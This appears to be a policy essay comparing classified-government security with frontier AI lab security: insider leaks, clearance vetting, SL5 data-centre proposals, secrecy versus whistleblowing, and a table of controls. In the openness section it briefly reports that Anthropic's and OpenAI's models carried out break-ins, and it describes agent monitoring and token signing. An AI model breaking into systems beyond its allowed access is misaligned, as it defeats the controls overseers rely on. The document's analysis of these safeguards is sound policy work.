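The government's own record shows that its methods don't guarantee security. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools. Internal reviewers estimated that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. Staff in the unit that developed the tools had shared administrator passwords, and the agency hadn't separated its most sensitive tools into compartments or monitored users on the system that held them. The reviewers blamed a culture that put developing new tools ahead of protecting them, and doubted the agency would have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the documents.

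These people had clearances and worked in guarded buildings on a classified network. Their unit also resembled an AI laboratory in some ways, since talented engineers were under pressure to build things quickly and found security rules a nuisance. The accredited building did little to protect their work from a member of the unit.

Clearance files can be stolen too. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records covering 21.5 million people. US officials suspected China. An AI company that collected private versions of the SF-86, the federal clearance questionnaire, would hold the same kind of information on fewer people, including debts and foreign relatives that a spy could exploit. It would have to protect these files nearly as well as its model weights.

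Companies can often change their systems faster than a government. OpenAI moved its frontier training offline about three months after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic built its prototype of isolated research systems between April and October 2026. It began signing all the tokens its models send internally, so that it can detect alterations, while developing its check on which weights produced an output. The signatures have so far caught one rare, harmless error.

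Government vetting is much slower than a private company's. In 2024, the fastest 90% of new Top Secret clearances took roughly eight months on average. A company that expects its methods to be out of date within a year can't wait that long for each new researcher. But companies mostly move faster than states in changing software and internal rules, since they can't build a concrete wall or redesign a chip much faster than a state can.

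### Ways to bring the state in

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work. It can't apply on its own, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for particular work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company's owners and requires certain executives to obtain clearances. If foreign owners might influence classified work, DCSA can require special arrangements. Several frontier developers have investors backed by Gulf governments, which DCSA would have to consider.

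A facility clearance doesn't automatically protect the company's own secrets. Employees can get clearances only if they need access to classified information for the contract, so the company can't use the clearance process to investigate everyone who handles the weights of its commercial models. The company could still gain experienced security staff, government contacts and perhaps useful warnings.

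Companies can also supply finished models to classified networks. By late 2024 the Defense Department could use Anthropic's Claude on systems for Secret information through Palantir and Amazon, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government protects the copy on a classified network, but the developer still has the same weights on its own systems, and a thief will take whichever copy is easier to reach.

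In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would take place in accredited data centers, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Company engineers would get practice working under classified rules. But the resulting weights could contain traces of secrets, so a company couldn't move them to its ordinary research network and study them freely.

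Nevo proposes the most ambitious plan, a two- to three-year national effort, led by the White House, to make SL5 possible. The government would first assess existing sites and build small pilot centers for running models, then build full-scale data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own these centers, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. He argues that companies won't invest enough on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because the first to slow down for security may lose to its rivals.

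His plan would only create the option to use SL5, so companies could continue their normal work until they needed it. This makes the burden on research much easier to accept. Later, someone would have to make the hard decision of whether a particular model is dangerous or valuable enough to move to SL5.

Government help can also give officials influence over a company. In early 2026 the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A laboratory that depended on the same department for clearances, buildings and access to its own weights would find refusing much harder.

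### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Measures that stop spies can also keep evidence of danger from people who might object. A safety researcher may not learn that researchers in another compartment have found the same worrying behavior in a model. Employees with little information can't easily tell whether their company's public claims are true, and those who know more may fear losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement if they speak up. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote an open letter arguing that such agreements prevented them from raising concerns.

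Outsiders have similar trouble judging security. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access and a fresh login every hour for administrators with powerful cloud accounts. According to ai.rud.is, the company removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. Publishing the caveats might well help a thief, but without them a reader can't tell whether a control covers every copy of the weights or only most.

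Openness can also improve security. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own models' break-ins, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar of Texas. If OpenAI had kept quiet to protect its reputation, Anthropic might have taken longer to find the break-ins.

Defenders of stricter secrecy can reply that the public doesn't need a training recipe to know that a model is dangerous. A company could limit the recipe to a small group while giving many more people access to test results and incident reports. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. It shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and promises that its agreements with staff won't stop them from raising safety concerns.

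Anthropic also plans to give outside reviewers reports with only the redactions that the law requires. They can publish their criticisms but can't reveal details such as a model's design, size or cost. Anthropic only has to arrange such a review if its models cross its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that outsiders can't judge the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can request one at other times. Outside reviewers would be more useful if they started before models reached that threshold, because the company would then have time to fix problems.

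The California law protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who noticed a problem by chance might have to rely on the state's more general protection for people who report illegal conduct.

Governments have inspectors general and congressional committees that can examine secret programs. AI companies could similarly let vetted outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. But if the information became classified, an employee who took it to a newspaper after those channels failed could face prison. This is a strong reason to keep safety findings unclassified unless they contain a real government secret.

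### Three sets of practices compared

The last column is based on what Anthropic and OpenAI have made public. "Not disclosed" means their main public accounts of their security give no details.

| Mechanism | Classified practice | Draft SL5 standard | Documented company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Named compartments with approved access lists | Separate roles for people who look after weights | OpenAI uses project "tents"; Anthropic has internal clearance levels |
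| Conversations | Soundproof SCIFs with strict limits on devices | SCIF rules; no wireless devices | Anthropic planned regular searches for hidden devices in 2024; soundproof rooms not disclosed |
| Links between sites | Type 1 encryption or two approved commercial layers | Two encryptors from different suppliers; guarded conduit for enclave traffic | Not disclosed |
| Separate networks | One network for each level of secrecy | Air-gapped network with weight enclaves | OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access; Anthropic has tested air-gapped prototypes |
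| Training cluster | Cleared users in a guarded building | Accelerators that verify their own software and resist tampering | Anthropic divides its networks and runs only approved programs; protection inside accelerators not disclosed |
| Outbound data | Guards and controlled removable media | Hardware limit on each weight enclave | Anthropic has limits; rates not disclosed |
| Monitoring | User activity monitoring and continuous vetting | More intensive at higher sensitivity levels | OpenAI monitors agents and can pause their work automatically; Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 |
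| Sensitive actions | Two-person rule | Two people, including a top-level custodian for operations on weights | Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights |
| Vetting | Federal investigation, normally for citizens only | Private SF-86, with interviews at the top two levels | Anthropic's criteria for internal clearances not disclosed |
| Accreditation | Official from outside the project | The company's own security chief or site manager | Anthropic commissions a yearly review of its procedures; independent approval of sites not disclosed |
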